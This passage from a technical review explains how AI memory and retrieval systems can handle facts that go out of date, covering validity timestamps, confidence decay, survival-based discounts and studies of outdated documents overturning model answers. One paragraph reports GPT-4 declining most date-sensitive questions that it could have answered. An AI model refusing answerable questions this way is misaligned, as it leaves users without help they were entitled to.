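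The same approach handles changes announced in advance. If a shop enters its July prices on 20 June, a system that always uses the newest entry will start quoting them eleven days early. A database that records when each price is valid can hold both prices and switch on 1 July.

Recording when each fact was valid prevents false conflicts. *TOKI* (2026) treats two facts as contradictory only if they give different values for the same thing and their periods of validity overlap. For example, port 8000 in May and port 8080 in late June are both correct, so there is no conflict to resolve.

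Recording times are still necessary. If the engineer discovers on 12 June that the new port was actually 8081 from the start, the correction and the mistake both have a valid time of 9 June. The later recording time shows which one to use. Keeping both times also lets an auditor reconstruct what the assistant had on file when it gave an answer. The auditor needs that record to distinguish stale answers from other mistakes.

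Finding out when a fact became true is the difficult part. In the graph-native store, the software that adds a record supplies its valid time, typically the time of the conversation in which the fact came up. For the handbook page, that could be 11 June, and the old port would again take precedence. *TEM* (2026) orders facts by when their sources entered memory, but acknowledges that this order doesn't establish when an event took effect. If a document gives no effective date, it is safer to leave the valid time blank and check any conflict against the live configuration than to fill in the upload date.

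Storing validity periods doesn't guarantee that a system will use them well. *Ground Truth First* (2026) cites a benchmark in which Zep, a memory system that keeps both kinds of time, scored 7.0 on questions about updated facts, while another system, Mem0, scored 18.0. In the paper's own test, a memory with separate dated versions led to 72 right answers out of 81, compared with 79 for a memory that described the history in prose. The paper attributes the gap to outdated versions reaching the model that wrote the answer.

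MemStrata avoids this by removing outdated records before the search. TEM keeps them available but labels them as historical. It assigns the labels using every stored version of a fact, before choosing which versions to retrieve. If it labeled only the retrieved versions, a search that found the 8000 note but missed the 8080 note would present the old port as current.

Keeping every version takes more storage and complicates queries. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) considers this unnecessary for most short-lived agents and recommends giving older memories less weight instead. That may be enough for an assistant that only has to remember one afternoon's work, but it would not fix the port example, where the wrong record is the newer one in the store.

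## Lowering confidence as a fact ages

Some reference data can't be refreshed or checked, such as a model's weights between training runs or something that a customer told an assistant only once. A designer can still lower the confidence of answers that rely on such data as it gets older. The usual way is to multiply the score by the estimated chance that the fact still holds:

$$c_{\text{adjusted}} = c \times P(\text{the fact still holds}).$$

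The system can multiply an answer's original score by the chance that the answer is still current because, as shown earlier, accuracy at score $c$ drops to about $c \times s$ when only a share $s$ of the right answers still hold. An answer with a score of 0.95 and an 88% chance of still being current gets 0.84, so it no longer passes a threshold of 0.9. The original score has to describe the data as it stood when the system recorded it. Scores recalibrated on recent audits already include some staleness, so multiplying them would count it twice.

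### A fixed half-life

The simplest estimate uses only data age. Brady (2026), in *Springdrift*, describes software that runs an AI agent for weeks or months at a time. It lowers the confidence of each remembered fact with the formula

$$c_t = c_0 \cdot 2^{-t/h},$$

where $c_0$ is the stored confidence, $t$ is the fact's age and $h$ is the half-life, 30 days by default. A fact stored at 0.96 has a confidence of 0.48 after 30 days and 0.24 after 60. Springdrift applies the formula when the agent reads a fact and leaves the stored value alone, so a designer could change the half-life later without correcting old records.

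The trouble is that every fact ages at the same rate. A date of birth and a share price both drop from 0.96 to 0.48 in a month, although the date of birth is as certain as ever and the share price was probably wrong within minutes. A threshold makes this worse. The time until a score reaches a threshold $\theta$ is

$$h \log_2 \frac{c_0}{\theta},$$

which is only 2.8 days for a score of 0.96 and a threshold of 0.9. To keep the date of birth above the threshold for a year, the designer would need a half-life of almost 11 years, and the share price would then stay above it for a year too.

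Springdrift also resolves conflicts between stored facts by keeping the one with the higher confidence. A port number noted ten days ago at 0.96 still has a confidence of 0.76, so Springdrift would keep it over a different one noted today at 0.7. Brady's evidence comes from one agent with one operator over 23 days, which is less than one half-life. He doesn't test whether the decay makes answers more accurate.

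*Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses the same 30-day half-life but lets feedback and frequent use raise the score again. Each acceptance adds 0.03 and each correction subtracts 0.08. The paper refers to "silent accepts", which suggests that an answer nobody corrects counts as accepted. This is risky because people often don't notice stale answers. A fact stored at 0.85 drops to 0.425 after 30 days, but ten uncorrected uses would bring it back to about 0.75, even if it was no longer true.

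### A half-life for each kind of fact

An obvious improvement is to give each kind of fact its own half-life. Mansoor and colleagues use five in their cache for web answers:

| Kind of question | Half-life |
|---|---|
| Traffic, weather and live streams | 30 seconds |
| Live scores and prices | 3 hours |
| Financial and other news | 15 hours |
| Company facts and policies | 16 days |
| History and definitions | 22 days |

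The last figure can't be right as an estimate of how long a fact stays true, since it would halve confidence in the date of a battle in about three weeks. The researchers derived these figures from changes to web pages, and a page can change without affecting the answer. They also needed a seven-day run to get stable estimates for the two slowest groups, and seven days is a short time for observing changes to historical facts. Underestimating how long facts stay true only causes unnecessary lookups in a cache, but if the data can't be refreshed, it would make the system reject answers that are still right.

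*Fortunate Recall* (2026) sets decay rates for ten categories of personal memory. Even the slowest, for facts about identity and relationships, has a half-life of 19 days, which leaves 34% of the starting value after a month and 0.2% after six. Rates like these might help an assistant choose which memories to bring up, but they don't show whether a fact is still true, since a user's sister is still her sister after six months.

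Using a bad decay rate can be worse than ignoring age. Karhade (2026), in *Not All Memories Age the Same*, ran 200 searches over about 118,000 simulated facts and measured how well each method ranked the current ones. On a scale where 1 is a perfect top five, ignoring age scored 0.274, while a single decay rate for everything scored 0.015 because it ranked permanent facts too low once they were old. Rates fitted to each kind of fact, setting and individual scored 0.260, still slightly worse than ignoring age. However, 26.3% of their top five results were current, compared with 25.3% when age was ignored.

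The age that matters also depends on the time the question is about. In *Chronofy*, Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026) tested a RAG system on 897 questions about the news. Favouring recent passages cut accuracy from 45.0% to 38.1%. Favouring passages dated close to the time the question was about raised it from 45.0% to 48.8% when the researchers supplied that time, but only to 45.9% when software inferred it from the question. A designer should therefore not lower confidence for age when someone asks who ran a company in 2019 and the system has a reliable record from that year.

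### Predicting how long each fact will last

Setting one half-life for each kind of fact still means using the same one for every football coach. *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) introduced a more specific approach, fact duration prediction, in which a model estimates how long an individual fact will stay true.

The test used 322 questions that people had typed into a search engine. Each question had a right answer for 2018 and one for 2021, and the two differed for 157 questions. The test covered two question-answering models, both trained on answers from 2018. T5 answers from what it learned in training, while DPR first retrieves passages from a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia. A separate calibrator for each model estimated the chance that an answer was right, using the probability the model gave its answer and the model's internal representation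 of the text.

The researchers set each threshold so that the answers above it were 55% accurate in 2018, then applied the same threshold to the 2021 answers.

| | T5, 2018 | T5, 2021 | DPR, 2018 | DPR, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 36.0% | 17.4% | 37.9% | 17.1% |
| Accuracy above the threshold | 55.0% | 27.2% | 55.0% | 22.4% |
| AUROC of the confidence score | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
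| Expected calibration error | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.43 |

T5's confidence scores ranked right answers above wrong ones almost as well in 2021 as in 2018, with AUROC falling by only 0.05. But the answers that passed the confidence threshold were half as accurate as the threshold was meant to ensure.

The table also helps explain why. By 2021, T5's overall accuracy had fallen to 48% of its 2018 level, and its accuracy above the threshold to 49%. If staleness caused the whole drop, confident answers went stale about as often as the rest, so the scores still ranked answers about as well as before but were all far too high. For DPR, the figures are 45% and 41%, so its confident answers may have gone stale slightly more often than the rest.

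#### The duration predictor

The predictor is built on BERT, a small language model from 2018. It works as follows:

1. Software turns the question and its answer into a statement, such as "The last Summer Olympic Games were held in Athens."
2. It adds the word "lasting" and two blanks, one for a number and one for a unit of time.
3. BERT processes the sentence, and a small extra network uses its representation of the blanks to estimate the duration, which is four years in this example.

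Zhang and Choi trained the predictor on 11,708 facts from Wikidata with known start and end dates. They also tried training it on news phrases such as "a new 12 month contract". These phrases helped with everyday events but were less useful for facts, because common sense is enough to tell seconds from years but not one year from two. The predictor was within three years of the true duration for about 65% of the facts, compared with 11% for a baseline that always guessed the average. Its average error was still more than eight years, probably because a few guesses about very long-lasting facts were wrong by decades.

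One version of the predictor spreads its probability over 13 possible durations. If $m$ is the time between the training data and the question, the discounted score is

$$c_m = c \times \sum_{d \ge m} P(d).$$

The other version gives a single duration $d$. It leaves the score alone if $d > m$ and otherwise sets it to zero.

Suppose an answer about a coach has a score of 0.9 and the data is three years old. If the first version assigns a 60% probability to durations of at least three years, the score drops to 0.54. The second version keeps the score at 0.9 if it predicts four years and cuts it to zero if it predicts two.

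#### What the discount achieved

The next table shows the 2021 results. For comparison, Zhang and Choi included an oracle, which sets the score to zero for exactly the questions whose answers had changed. They also tried lowering every score by the same amount, chosen to match the average reduction in the version with 13 durations.

| Adjustment | T5 calibration error | T5 accuracy above threshold | DPR calibration error | DPR accuracy above threshold |
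|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.265 | 27.2% | 0.433 | 22.4% |
| Same reduction for every answer | 0.180 | 30.5% | 0.259 | 25.6% |
| Single predicted duration | 0.185 | 32.4% | 0.268 | 26.1% |
| Spread over 13 durations | 0.131 | 29.3% | 0.235 | 43.5% |
| Oracle | 0.116 | 47.8% | 0.172 | 38.7% |

Spreading the probability over 13 durations cut the calibration error by about half for both models. It helped T5's threshold much less, where the answers that passed were 29.3% accurate against a target of 55%. The improvements can differ because calibration error averages over all answers, while threshold accuracy depends only on the answers that pass.

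Lowering every score by the same amount is equivalent to raising the threshold. For T5, this uniform reduction gave slightly higher threshold accuracy (30.5%) than the 13-duration discount, so the individual predictions made T5's scores better calibrated without making its threshold more useful. The stricter threshold did little for either model, which fits the earlier argument that a higher threshold can't remove staleness that affects scores evenly.

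The 43.5% for DPR is higher than the oracle's 38.7%. The extra accuracy can't come from better information about which facts changed, because the oracle is given every change. It probably comes from the predictor lowering most scores a little, including those of many wrong answers that were never right, while the oracle leaves every unchanged question at its full score. The paper doesn't report how many answers passed, and with only 322 questions there may have been very few.

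Even the oracle fell short of 55%. The models may always have done worse on the unchanged questions, or the people who supplied the 2021 answers may have worded some differently, which would matter because the test required an exact match.

Zhang and Choi also gave DPR a 2021 copy of Wikipedia without adjusting its confidence scores. Its accuracy rose from 17.1% to 19.6%, but its calibration error was still 0.370 and its threshold accuracy was 25.4%. Since newer documents produced a few more right answers and discounting the old ones made the scores better calibrated, designers should probably do both if they can.

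They combined the two approaches by having T5 answer from memory unless the fact had at least a 50% chance of having changed, in which case DPR searched the 2021 Wikipedia. This got 20.5% of the questions right while searching for only 45.7% of them. Searching every time got 19.6% right, but the difference is only about three questions, so the reduction in searches is the more convincing result.

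Finally, the researchers gave GPT-4 the same questions, along with its knowledge cutoff and the current date. They report that it declined to answer 86% of them, including 95% of those whose answers had changed between 2018 and 2021 and 79% of the rest. They conclude that it declines too often, but their count may be too high because they treated any reply that mentions the cutoff or real-time information as a refusal. In one ChatGPT reply printed in the paper, the model names the US president correctly and then warns that this may have changed, an answer a designer would probably be happy with.

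### Taking the start date into account

Zhang and Choi's discount compares a fact's duration with the age of the data but doesn't account for how long the fact had already been true when the data was recorded. Suppose an official begins a four-year term in January 2022, and a system records the official's name in January 2025. In January 2027, someone asks who holds the office. The predictor correctly estimates a duration of four years, and the data is two years old, so the discount doesn't lower confidence. But the term had one year left when the system recorded the name, so it ended in January 2026.

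Zhang and Choi left out the start date for simplicity and acknowledge the errors this causes. One of their examples asks when a volcano last erupted in Iceland. In 2018 the answer was 2010, and the system predicted that this answer would last ten years. Only three years had passed since 2018 by 2021, so the prediction gave no reason to doubt the answer. But ten years from the 2010 eruption is 2020, and a new eruption began in March 2021.

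The repair is to ask how likely the fact is to last longer, given that it has lasted this long already. Let $T$ be the fact's total duration and let $S(x)$ be the chance that $T$ is greater than $x$. If the fact was $a$ years old when the system recorded it and $m$ years have passed since then, the chance that it still holds is

$$P(T > a+m \mid T > a) = \frac{S(a+m)}{S(a)}.$$

This is called conditional survival. The division excludes durations shorter than $a$ years, because the fact had already lasted that long. For the official, every term lasts at least three years and none lasts five, so $S(3) = 1$ and $S(5) = 0$. The chance is 0/1 = 0, so the system should stop giving the name.

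A fact's age when recorded matters just as much when the predictor gives a range of durations. Suppose it gives a 10% chance of one year, 30% of two years, 40% of four years and 20% of ten years. For a fact that was three years old when recorded, Zhang and Choi's sum gives a 90% chance that it still holds two years later. Conditional survival gives 0.2/0.6, or 33%, because a fact that has lasted three years could have a duration of four or ten years, and only the ten-year duration reaches year five.

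A designer with good records can estimate conditional survival by counting. Suppose a company has records of 200 port assignments that lasted at least a year, and 170 of those lasted at least 18 months. If a port had been in use for a year when the assistant recorded it, the record has an 85% chance of still being right six months later. Multiplying by 0.85 lowers a score of 0.96 to 0.82. Ports still in use complicate the count, since nobody knows yet whether a 14-month-old assignment will reach 18 months. Leaving these out or treating them as ended would distort the estimate. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with durations, has standard methods for including them.

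Even if nobody knows the start date, the age of the data gives some information. If a four-year term is recorded at a random moment, it could have started at any point in the previous four years. Two years later, it will still be running only if it was less than half over when recorded, so there is a 50% chance that the record is still correct. Under the single-duration rule, confidence would still be full.

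### When older facts are safer

A half-life relies on the Poisson assumption from the last section, that a change is equally likely at any moment. So $S(x) = e^{-\lambda x}$, and

$$\frac{S(a+m)}{S(a)} = \frac{e^{-\lambda(a+m)}}{e^{-\lambda a}} = e^{-\lambda m}.$$

If the chance of a change stays constant over time, the start date cancels out and can be ignored. With fixed terms, the chance jumps at the end of the term. Karhade's results suggest that for many other kinds of information, it falls over time.

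Karhade measured how long values lasted in 107 Wikipedia articles and the records of 1,163 simulated patients, and fitted a Weibull curve to each group of similar facts:

$$S(x) = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{x}{\tau}\right)^{\kappa}\right).$$

$\tau$ sets the timescale and $\kappa$ sets the shape. If $\kappa$ is 1, the curve has a constant half-life. A change becomes more likely as the value ages if $\kappa$ is above 1, and less likely if it is below 1. For Wikipedia, $\kappa$ was between 0.17 and 0.35 in all six groups that Karhade fitted. It was also below 1 in nine of the ten patient groups. The exception, at 1.48, was chemotherapy drugs, which doctors give on fixed schedules.

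For the main text of Wikipedia articles, the fitted values were $\tau = 589$ days and $\kappa = 0.329$. Suppose a system checked two passages 100 days ago, when one was new and the other was 1,000 days old. Conditional survival gives the new passage a 57% chance of being unchanged since the check and the old one a 96% chance.

Shortcuts can give very different answers. Counting only the time since the last check gives both passages 57%, while counting only total age gives the older one 29%, even though someone confirmed it 100 days ago. Karhade's ranking formula applies the curve to a record's age alone, so it would benefit from conditional survival too. Using age alone might help explain why the fitted rates did no better than ignoring age, though the paper doesn't test that.

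Each group probably mixes passages that editors often change with passages they rarely touch, and after 1,000 days most of the survivors are the rarely touched ones. Karhade suggests a selection effect of this kind. A passage doesn't become more stable by lasting a long time, so knowing a fact's age would help less if the groups were more specific.

The Wikipedia figures also overstate how quickly facts go out of date. Karhade counts a change when the embedding of the new text is far enough from that of the old text, so a thorough rewrite can count even if everything in the original was still true. A designer should fit the curve to changes in the answer itself, such as a new port number or a different office-holder.

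### Early and simultaneous changes

Conditional survival still doesn't identify which officials will resign early. Suppose 100 mayors are each one year into a four-year term, and past records suggest that four of them will leave during the next year. A year later, the formula multiplies all 100 scores by 0.96. If every score started at 0.98, they are all now about 0.94 and pass a threshold of 0.9, including the scores for answers naming the four mayors who have left.

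The discount has worked as intended, because 0.94 is a fair estimate for the group. But nothing in the data separates the four from the rest, as with the two companies' identical notes earlier. Zhang and Choi give the example of a fact that normally changes once a decade but this time changes after a year. The capture of Nicolás Maduro was similar, since no record of how long presidents usually stay in office would have predicted it.

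Many facts can also change at once. A shop might leave its prices alone for eleven months and then change almost half of them in one day. A confidence discount of 4% a month would be right on average, but slightly too large in most months and far too small when the new price list comes out. For facts that change this way, the designer should use the date of the next expected price list if possible.

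Past durations may also be a poor guide to future ones. Zhang and Choi point out that the record for world's tallest building is broken more often as technology improves. A curve fitted to the whole twentieth century would then lower confidence too slowly today.

### Answers that depend on several facts

A spending total may depend on dozens of prices, any of which could have changed. Syed and colleagues give each piece of evidence a value that combines the reliability of its source with exponential decay over time, and they cap the answer's confidence at the lowest of these values.

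When an answer needs several facts, the chance that they all still hold can't be higher than the chance for the least certain one. Suppose an answer needs three facts, each with a 90% chance of still holding. If the facts change independently, the chance that all three still hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. If a single event, such as a company reorganisation, would change all three, the chance could be as high as the 90% limit. A designer who doesn't know how the facts are connected could use the product as a more cautious estimate.

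In a test on 897 news questions, the weakest-link score was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.479. The language model's own confidence scored 0.556. Syed and colleagues report that the weakest-link score flagged 84 of the 341 confident but wrong answers (24.6%). But it flagged 29.4% of all answers, so flagging the same number at random would have included about 100 of the 341.

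The test limited how much the method could help. The benchmark supplied passages that were already relevant to each question, so their validity scores varied little, and the researchers used one decay rate for all news. Their results on patient records support using different rates. The best rate for finding diagnoses was zero, while the best rate for laboratory results was the fastest of the four types they tested.

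### Newer ways to predict how long facts last

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 use language models newer than BERT to judge how long information will last. The best evidence is for a simpler question, whether an answer will change at all. The small classifier that Pletenev and colleagues trained, described earlier, predicts this better than much larger general models. A system could use its label to avoid lowering confidence in a date of birth, but the label doesn't distinguish a share price from the name of a mayor, because both can change.

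Other systems predict when information will expire. In the search system described in *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (2026), a language model makes this prediction for each query from the top documents, their publication times and signs of how authoritative their sources are. If the model is uncertain, the system examines the case further and, if necessary, sends it to a person. Unlike a fixed half-life, a date chosen for each query can adapt to events. However, the system's final judgement on timeliness is pass or fail, so it treats a document just inside the cutoff the same as a new one.

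*STALE* (2026), a benchmark for outdated memories in AI agents, asks a language model for the latest plausible date on which a user's situation would still apply. The prompt tells the model to calculate an exact end date from phrases such as "for 6 weeks", use common sense for temporary conditions, and choose a date far in the future for lasting changes such as a move to a new city. This method counts from the date the situation began and, in principle, handles explicit durations well. But the benchmark uses the prompt to decide when its test questions can be asked, so it requests the longest plausible period. A designer who used that date to lower confidence over time would leave it too high for most facts. It would be more useful to ask for the dates by which 10%, 50% and 90% of similar facts would have changed, because those three points give a rough survival curve.

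*Chronocept* (2025) predicts a curve over time for each statement. The curve can be lopsided and peak after publication, which suits an announcement about an event next month. However, the paper describes the curve as a probability density, which shows how a statement's relevance is distributed over time. A designer needs the chance that the statement is true on a particular day. For a permanent fact, that chance stays near 1 forever, while a density has to spread a total of 1 over all that time and so stays close to zero.

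When a fact has changed several times before, its history may predict how long it will stay valid better than a language model can. *HALO* (2025) computes a half-life for each fact from the average time between its past updates, and filters out the fact when its estimated validity drops below a threshold. This could distinguish a football club that replaces its coach every year from one that rarely does. The method needs enough past changes to average, and a half-life still doesn't account for fixed terms.

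Better predictions may not improve overall accuracy much. When *Caching for the Future* (2026) removed type-specific decay from an agent's memory system, the system's accuracy at recalling facts and recognising stale ones changed by no more than 1.3 percentage points. But the paper's measure of how well the system handled unfamiliar time gaps fell from 10.8 to 1.9, so decay may matter more when data is older or newer than anything in the designer's tests.

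The newer methods can use more context than Zhang and Choi's predictor, and some can account for when a fact became true. It is less clear whether they make thresholds more reliable, because most of this work measures labels, rankings or overall accuracy. A designer can repeat Zhang and Choi's test with old audit records by setting a threshold on answers from one period, applying the discount to answers from a later period, and checking the accuracy above the threshold and how many answers still pass.

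## Telling the model when its evidence stops applying

Lowering a confidence score can stop a system from acting on an old document, but it doesn't help the language model write an answer from that document. The model may have learned something newer in training. For example, doctors used to give beta-blockers routinely after a heart attack, even to patients whose hearts still pumped well. Later guidance withdrew or narrowed that advice. If a hospital's assistant retrieves the old guideline, the model has to choose between the guideline and its own training.

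### When the model and the document disagree

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "context-memory conflict" for a contradiction between the supplied text and what the model learned. An intra-memory conflict is a contradiction within the training data, for instance between articles written before and after a fact changed. Such a change can cause both kinds of conflict.

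In a context-memory conflict, either the retrieved document or what the model learned in training can be out of date. In the beta-blocker example the document is outdated, but a model trained before the change could just as easily repeat the old advice when the assistant retrieves the new guideline. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) notes that models make mistakes in both directions. Always trusting the document would therefore stop the model from overriding current guidelines with old advice, but would make it follow outdated documents more often.

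When a model's trained knowledge conflicts with a document, there is good evidence that the trained knowledge is often the outdated one. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about medical guidelines that had changed. Without any documents, GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time, the outdated one 15% of the time, and the other wrong recommendations only 3% of the time, so most of its errors probably came from old knowledge rather than guessing.

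*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) reports that eight models gave the outdated verdict on 32% to 41% of 512 medical questions. There were only three possible verdicts, so random guessing would have picked the outdated one a third of the time, which makes this weaker evidence than it looks.

Designers can't reliably settle conflicts by comparing the document's date with the model's training cutoff. Guan and colleagues found that accuracy fell gradually for newer guidelines, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. A document from a year before the cutoff may still be newer than what the model learned in training.

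Sometimes the model has learned both the older and the newer fact but answers with the older one. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026), starting the prompt with a date produced the newer fact in 61% to 81% of such cases. The figure covers only cases where the researchers had shown that the model could produce the newer fact, but adding the date to a prompt takes almost no effort.

### How an outdated document overturns a right answer

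*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) is the most detailed study of the opposite problem. It collects 317 cases where official advice or rules had changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in online platform policies. One is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, which had required courts to defer to federal agencies for four decades.

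The test has three steps:

1. The model answers the question without any documents. The researchers keep only the questions it gets right.
2. The model answers again with one outdated document in the prompt.
3. Another language model classifies the new answer as current, outdated or unclear. Anything other than current counts as overturned.

The first step matters because it removes mistakes the model would have made anyway. The automatic classifier is fairly reliable, matching the final human labels on 185 of 200 answers. The documents are simpler than real guidelines, which run to many pages and contain qualifications. Each document is a single recommendation with a year, written from an official source.

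The researchers varied two parts of the prompt. The header either gave just the document's year or also called the document "most current". The prompt also either left the model to decide how to use the document or told it to follow the document over its prior knowledge. These are the shares of right medical answers that the outdated document overturned:

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
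| Neutral header, no instruction | 37% | 30% |
| "Most current" header, no instruction | 61% | 34% |
| Neutral header, told to follow the document | 75% | 66% |
| "Most current" header, told to follow the document | 76% | 66% |

With the neutral header, the instruction made 19 more of each model's answers wrong and corrected none. The "most current" label clearly harmed only Qwen's answers, and only without the instruction.

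Outside medicine, the neutral prompt caused Qwen to lose 29% to 44% of its right answers and Llama to lose 15% to 17%, depending on the field. Adding both the label and the instruction raised these losses to 35% to 62% for Qwen and 20% to 42% for Llama. Larger models were no safer overall. With the label and the instruction, Llama-3.1-70B lost 91% of its right answers about medicine but only 17% of those about software.

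The high figures arose partly because the prompt instructed the model to follow the document if there was a conflict, and following it meant giving the old answer. The 30% and 37% figures are better estimates of how often these models misjudge an old document on their own.

The same caution applies to GPT-5.5's result in medicine, where it lost 74 of its 83 right answers (89%). Ahmed and colleagues don't state which instruction that test used, but they report it beside the results for models told to follow the document, so it probably used the same wording. The 89% therefore isn't comparable with the 30% and 37%. GPT-5.5 lost 12 of 46 right answers in law, 2 of 18 in software, and 2 of 15 in platform policy.

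### How many outdated documents a system can tolerate

Telling models to ignore documents would be a mistake. When the researchers replaced each outdated medical document with its current counterpart and told six Qwen and Llama models to follow it, each model answered at least 86 of the 87 questions correctly. The current documents corrected 97% to 100% of the answers that the models had got wrong without them, and turned no right answers into wrong ones.

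Whether retrieval helps overall depends on how many of the documents are outdated. If accuracy is $A_0$ without documents, $A_{\text{new}}$ with current ones and $A_{\text{old}}$ with outdated ones, retrieval raises accuracy as long as the outdated share is below

$$\frac{A_{\text{new}} - A_0}{A_{\text{new}} - A_{\text{old}}}.$$

Qwen-7B got 51 of the 87 medical questions right without a document and 86 right with a current one. With an outdated document, it still got 12 of those 51 right. Assuming outdated documents never corrected a wrong answer, the limit is (86 − 51)/(86 − 12), or 47%.

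GPT-5.5 had 83 right answers, and nine of them stayed right when it was given the outdated document. If it answered all 87 questions and would follow a current document every time, its limit is (87 − 83)/(87 − 9), or about 5%. A model that already answers most questions correctly gains few right answers from current documents and loses many to outdated ones. All the questions in this test are about advice that has changed, so the limit applies to documents retrieved for such questions.

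### The same document on two dates

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether the date of a question affects a model's answer. They used 50 cases where official sources show when the old advice stopped applying. Each model saw the same old evidence, instructions and two possible answers twice, once with a question date before that point and once with a date after it. They didn't compare an outdated document with a current one because the text would also differ, which would hide the effect of the date.

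One version of the prompt gave only the dates. The other two also stated when the evidence stopped applying, one in prose and the other in a small table. The score was the share of old answers while the evidence was valid minus the share after it stopped applying. A score of 1 means the model switched correctly every time, and 0 means the date made no overall difference.

| Model | Dates only | End of validity in prose | End of validity in a table |
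|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

When the prompt stated the end of validity, Qwen-72B switched in all 50 cases in both the prose and table formats. Llama-70B switched in 47 cases with prose and in all 50 with the table. When the prompt gave dates alone, the two models switched in only six and seven cases.

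Much of this contrast comes from what the prompts contain. Two dates show how old the evidence is, but they don't show whether anything has replaced it. A model can work that out only if it learned when the advice changed, which models rarely do. Guan and colleagues asked GPT-5 whether it agreed with old and new recommendations as of each year from 2000 to 2026. Its answers switched at the right year for only 3.6% of the guideline pairs.

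The test was also easier than real use. Once the prompt included the date when the evidence stopped applying, the model only had to compare two dates and rule out one of two listed answers, which left the right one. A real assistant isn't given such a list, so after ruling out the old answer, it still has to recall the new one or look it up.

The smaller models often failed even at this easier task. A designer who uses a small model should have ordinary software compare the dates and remove documents that no longer apply.

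#### Asking the model whether a document is outdated

In another test, the two smaller models labelled each medical recommendation as current, superseded or uncertain, using its date and the date of the question. Qwen-7B labelled only one of the 87 outdated recommendations superseded, but it labelled another 76 uncertain. It labelled 86 of the 87 current ones correctly, so treating any label other than "current" as a warning would have caught 77 outdated recommendations with one false alarm. Llama-8B labelled all 87 outdated recommendations superseded, but also 39 of the current ones.

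Qwen's result may be less impressive than it looks, because the test included no old recommendations that were still valid. A model that simply discounted older recommendations could have done equally well.

Qwen also gave wrong answers after labelling a document uncertain. It got 36 of 49 such questions wrong when a separate prompt told it to follow the documents. If a designer uses such labels, software should act on them before the model answers.

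#### Inside the model

Ahmed and colleagues also copied the large models' internal representation of the question date from one prompt into the other. This shifted the answers about as much as changing the date in the text, while copying the document's unchanged date did almost nothing. Copying at the first layer is nearly the same as editing the prompt, so the results from later layers were more informative. Some of the components that carried the effect also helped with ordinary date comparisons and with deciding whether a number exceeds a limit, so the models seem to use a general comparison process. This doesn't yet offer a repair, because pushing Qwen-7B's internal state towards current answers corrected at most 2 of 14 overturned medical answers, no better than random pushes.

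### When dates mislead the model

Dates had little effect when the prompt contained one document, but they can have a large and sometimes harmful effect when it contains two conflicting versions. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) gave models an older and a newer version of the same Wikipedia page, each with the date of its last revision. One question asked which team a hockey player belonged to on a given day, and the two versions named different teams. Each version also had a collection date, the day a system fetched it.

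The collection date should make no difference, since fetching an old page doesn't update it. The researchers gave one version the same collection date as the question and the other the following day's date. But accuracy was 38 to 51 percentage points lower when the older version had the question's date than when the newer one did. Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy fell from 77% to 28%. Telling the five open models to ignore collection dates left the losses about the same size. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were much less affected, so the problem may matter less with the newest models.

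Including genuine collection dates in the prompt didn't help either. Accuracy was 4 to 15 points lower with them than without them, although only three of the five differences remained statistically significant after correction. A designer needs collection dates to schedule refreshes, but should probably keep them out of the prompt unless a test shows that they help.

In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) gave models the current date and each passage's last-modified date, and told them to prefer the newest information. Even when the prompt included the current passage, adding outdated ones cut performance by at least 20%. When the search found only outdated passages, the models did worse than with no passages. Without passages they tended to say they were unsure, but outdated passages led them to give confident wrong answers. A system with a confidence threshold could therefore give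 a stale answer where it would otherwise have harmlessly refused.

### Ranking newer documents first

Another approach is to keep outdated documents from reaching the model. Ahmed and colleagues tested a re-ranker, which reorders search results before the model reads them. It scores each document with the formula

$$\text{score} = 0.5 \times \text{similarity} + 0.5 \times \text{recency} + 0.1 \times \text{supersession}.$$

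Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the index to 1 for the newest. Supersession is 1 if the document contains explicit wording about one rule replacing another, and 0 otherwise. For each question, the researchers put one current document and two outdated ones in the index, then measured how often the model's final answer was wrong.

| Field and model | Correct dates: plain search | Correct dates: re-ranked | No dates: plain search | No dates: re-ranked |
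|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen-7B | 64.0% | 54.0% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 61.0% | 75.0% | 71.0% |
| Medicine, Qwen-7B | 60.9% | 56.3% | 59.8% | 57.5% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62.1% | 52.9% | 49.4% | 50.6% |

With correct dates, the re-ranker cut errors by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, and three of the four improvements were statistically significant. Without dates, none of the changes were statistically significant. With incorrect dates, the re-ranker never chose the current document in any field, which was worse than plain search. A system can easily end up with incorrect dates if it relies on upload dates, as with the old handbook page earlier.

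The percentages correspond to counts out of all 100 legal and 87 medical questions. They therefore seem to include questions the models would have got wrong without any documents, and aren't comparable with the earlier shares of overturned answers.

More than half of the answers were still wrong with correct dates, possibly because of how the formula weighs recency. In an index that covers 20 years, a document that is two years newer gains only 0.5 × 2/20 = 0.05 points. An older document makes up the difference if its similarity is 0.1 higher. In a simpler test by the same researchers, a recency rule with correct dates cut the overturned answers from 16 of 66 to none for GPT-4o and from 27 of 77 to none for Claude. A designer who trusts the dates may do better to pick the newest document on the same matter than to combine age and similarity into one score.

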